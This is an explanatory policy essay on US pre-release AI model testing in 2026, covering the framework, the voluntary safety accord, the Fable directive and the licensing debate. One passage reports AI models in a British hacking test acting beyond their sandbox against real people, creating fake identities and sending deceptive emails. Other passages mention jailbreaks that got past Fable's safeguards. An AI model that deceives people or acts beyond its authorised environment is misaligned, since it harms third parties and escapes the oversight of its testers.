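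The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director later withheld key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Descriptions of the framework therefore rely largely on what unnamed people remembered or chose to share from the August briefings.

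### The September accord

The framework covers government tests before release, while the September accord covers companies' internal practices. The accord's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists those who signed the accord with Trump on 29 September: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Microsoft took part in the August meeting, but it is not among the six companies.

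Under the accord's four voluntary steps, companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text leaves open the possibility that laws might later require these steps. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other". It is unclear how they would police each other, since each company has its own auditor and board committee.

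Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Among the experts they interviewed, Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's break-ins. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

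Developers can't be fined for breaking a moral obligation. The closest thing to a legal sanction may be the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices, which it has long used against companies that break their published privacy promises. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but had no working controls might face a similar case. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which is harder when the promise uses a word as vague as "robust".

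On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would help to lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is another vice chair. Anthropic therefore answers for its promises partly to an official who, a federal judge found, took part in retaliation against it.

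The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The table shows what they agreed to, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
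| Bring basic standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's controls deal with a danger that the July break-ins exposed and that a review just before launch would miss. They are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

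The dates make the first round of checks look weak, however. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit. A board committee that meets on 31 January could be reviewing controls that took effect that day. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, so a company could meet every deadline and leave outsiders no better informed.

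### Whether a developer can refuse

Zvi Mowshowitz supported the order but called it effectively a licensing requirement. He expected every frontier developer to take part because a company that refused the president would suffer for it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Section 3(c) of the order rules out mandatory licensing, but critics think it protects developers only from a formal rule, not from informal pressure.

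The law firm Ropes & Gray described how review could become compulsory without any threat from the White House. Voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the accepted standard of care, meaning what a court or customer expects of a responsible company. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Heron skips the review, and criminals then use Heron to shut down a power station. The victims could argue in court that every comparable company had let the government test its model first. Before signing a contract, an insurer or a large customer might also ask whether the government had tested Heron. The firm adds that a company that stays out could face informal pressure and damage to its reputation.

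Voluntary review differs from licensing because a developer can still release its model if officials do nothing. A company can still decide that an early launch is worth a higher risk of lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits also spreads ordinary safety practices, which few people would call government permits.

The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 came closer to licensing, because officials approved each customer. No law required OpenAI to wait, but if the company believed that Commerce might otherwise treat it as it had treated Anthropic, the arrangement differed little from licensing in practice.

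Thierer is right that the present system is more arbitrary than Biden's, which published its threshold and applied the same reporting duty to every developer above it. He is less clearly right about the burden, because Biden's duty was compulsory and the August framework is formally optional. The heaviest burden on a developer this year came from the June directive, which relied on a different law.

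High participation can't settle whether voluntary review works. Companies may join because they fear punishment, or because joining is little burden when officials will test a nearly finished model while the company prepares its launch anyway. Meta's case is slightly more informative. The White House publicly pressed Meta in June to join CAISI's testing, and by August, Nolan reported, it was among the companies that had agreed to the framework. Meta could therefore hold out for a while, but this is little evidence of what would have happened if it had released a model that alarmed officials.

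### What the June directive shows about refusal

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic ten days later. The voluntary review system did not exist yet. Agencies had until August to design it, so Anthropic could not have refused a review under it. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. According to the administration, Anthropic refused a request to hold back or withdraw the model.

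The timing also does not show that the order caused the directive. Commerce relied on export-control law, which it could have used in May, and in April officials had already opposed expanding Project Glasswing.

The sequence does show that cooperating with a test does not protect a company from later compulsion, and that the disclaimer in Section 3(c) is worth less when officials can stop a release under another law.

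In a July warning to Congress, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, linked export controls to ignoring the voluntary process. His warning is stronger evidence for the critics than the dates are, because the directive alone did not establish that link. But it does not show that anyone has been penalized for declining a review.

Even a credible threat might not be enough if review caused a long delay. Fable was offline for 19 days. If a review delayed Heron's launch by the full 30 days, a developer that cared only about lost sales would do better to refuse, even if it knew that refusing would bring a 19-day shutdown. But a shutdown also drives away customers and carries legal risks, and nobody knows in advance how long it will last. Still, the comparison suggests that the threat works best when officials ask for little. Officials would learn more about the threat's strength from a developer that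 accepted a long delay than from one that accepted a month of testing alongside its launch preparations.

### What review has changed so far

A review could help by changing a model's safeguards, delaying its release, or giving defenders time to repair their systems. Three cases from June and July give some idea of how often this happens. All three came before agencies finished the framework, so they are evidence only about informal testing.

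Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards within three days of its release, although officials had helped test the safeguards. Anthropic built a better classifier only after the Commerce Department intervened. Sam Altman did not describe the changes OpenAI made during its talks over GPT-5.6, so they could have been important repairs or minor adjustments to the customer list. Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, according to Forlini. That shows Google was willing to take part, but not that the tests improved the model.

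The tests may have been useful even though they missed the Fable jailbreak. Suppose a model has one serious jailbreak that takes an average of 1,000 hours of skilled work to find. Ten testers who each spend 150 hours on it during a 30-day review have about a 78% chance of finding it. After release, 5,000 users who each try for two hours are almost certain to find it. A review can therefore catch most serious jailbreaks and still miss some that the public finds in the first week. Officials would need to publish both what they caught and what they missed for anyone to judge their work.

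The clearest changes, to Fable and GPT-5.6, came when the government had just used compulsion or when a company had reason to fear it. This is awkward for supporters of voluntary review, because the cases that best show its effect are also the ones in which it looks least voluntary. But two cases are too few to prove that developers ignore gentler requests, and a developer that fixed a problem after an informal request might never mention it.

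Delays are just as hard to interpret, because companies also hold models back for their own reasons. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before Brockman signed the accord. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model at all, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. If a government review had been under way, officials might have claimed credit for a decision OpenAI would have made without them.

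Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a government tester can disclose. In August it reported that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions came from a few connected behaviours, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It still did not fully understand why they had moved from the test environment to real targets.

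A fair comparison would need the number and type of tests each model took, so the figures don't prove that Mythos 5 is more dangerous. But other testers can learn from them what to guard against, and they led the institute to start building new network controls and live monitoring. They also revealed a mistake by the institute that would have been easy to hide in a secret review. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research by November.

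### Records that could settle the dispute

Most of the missing evidence consists of dates, counts and short descriptions. The government could publish it a few months after each release without revealing any of the NSA's test tasks.

| Record | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Models submitted, and whether the NSA classed each as covered | Whether the review reaches the most dangerous models |
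| Days from the developer's request to the NSA's decision, and days of testing | Whether officials keep to 30 days in practice |
| The release date planned before the review, and the actual date | How much delay the review causes |
| Refusals, and any government action against the company in the following year | Whether a developer can say no |
| Serious findings, and what the developer changed in response | Whether the tests improve models |
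| Flaws that partners found with the model, and how many they had patched by public release | Whether defenders gain anything from the head start |

A record of formal refusals could be empty even if no company felt free to refuse, because a company may agree to a review only after officials threaten it. Developers should also be able to report requests that went beyond the framework, such as a demand for more than 30 days or for a veto over customers. One company that declined a review, released its model and suffered no penalty would be better evidence that the process is voluntary than ten companies that joined.

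The number of flaws patched before release is the closest measure of whether the order achieves its purpose. Suppose partners use Heron to find 500 serious flaws and fix 70 before its public release. Attackers with Heron could still look for the other 430. The repair rate would be similar to that in Project Glasswing's first update, where 75 of 530 reported flaws had been fixed, and would suggest that maintainers needed money and staff more than a longer review. If partners had fixed 400, their head start would have been well worth the delay in release.

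Developers could publish a review's dates, its main findings and their own response without waiting for the government to do so. They could include these in a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests when it is released, if the framework's nondisclosure terms allow it. Those terms are meant to protect developers' secrets, but they could also stop developers from describing what officials asked for. The auditors that companies have agreed to hire by 31 December could check such an account if they had access to the company's correspondence with the government.
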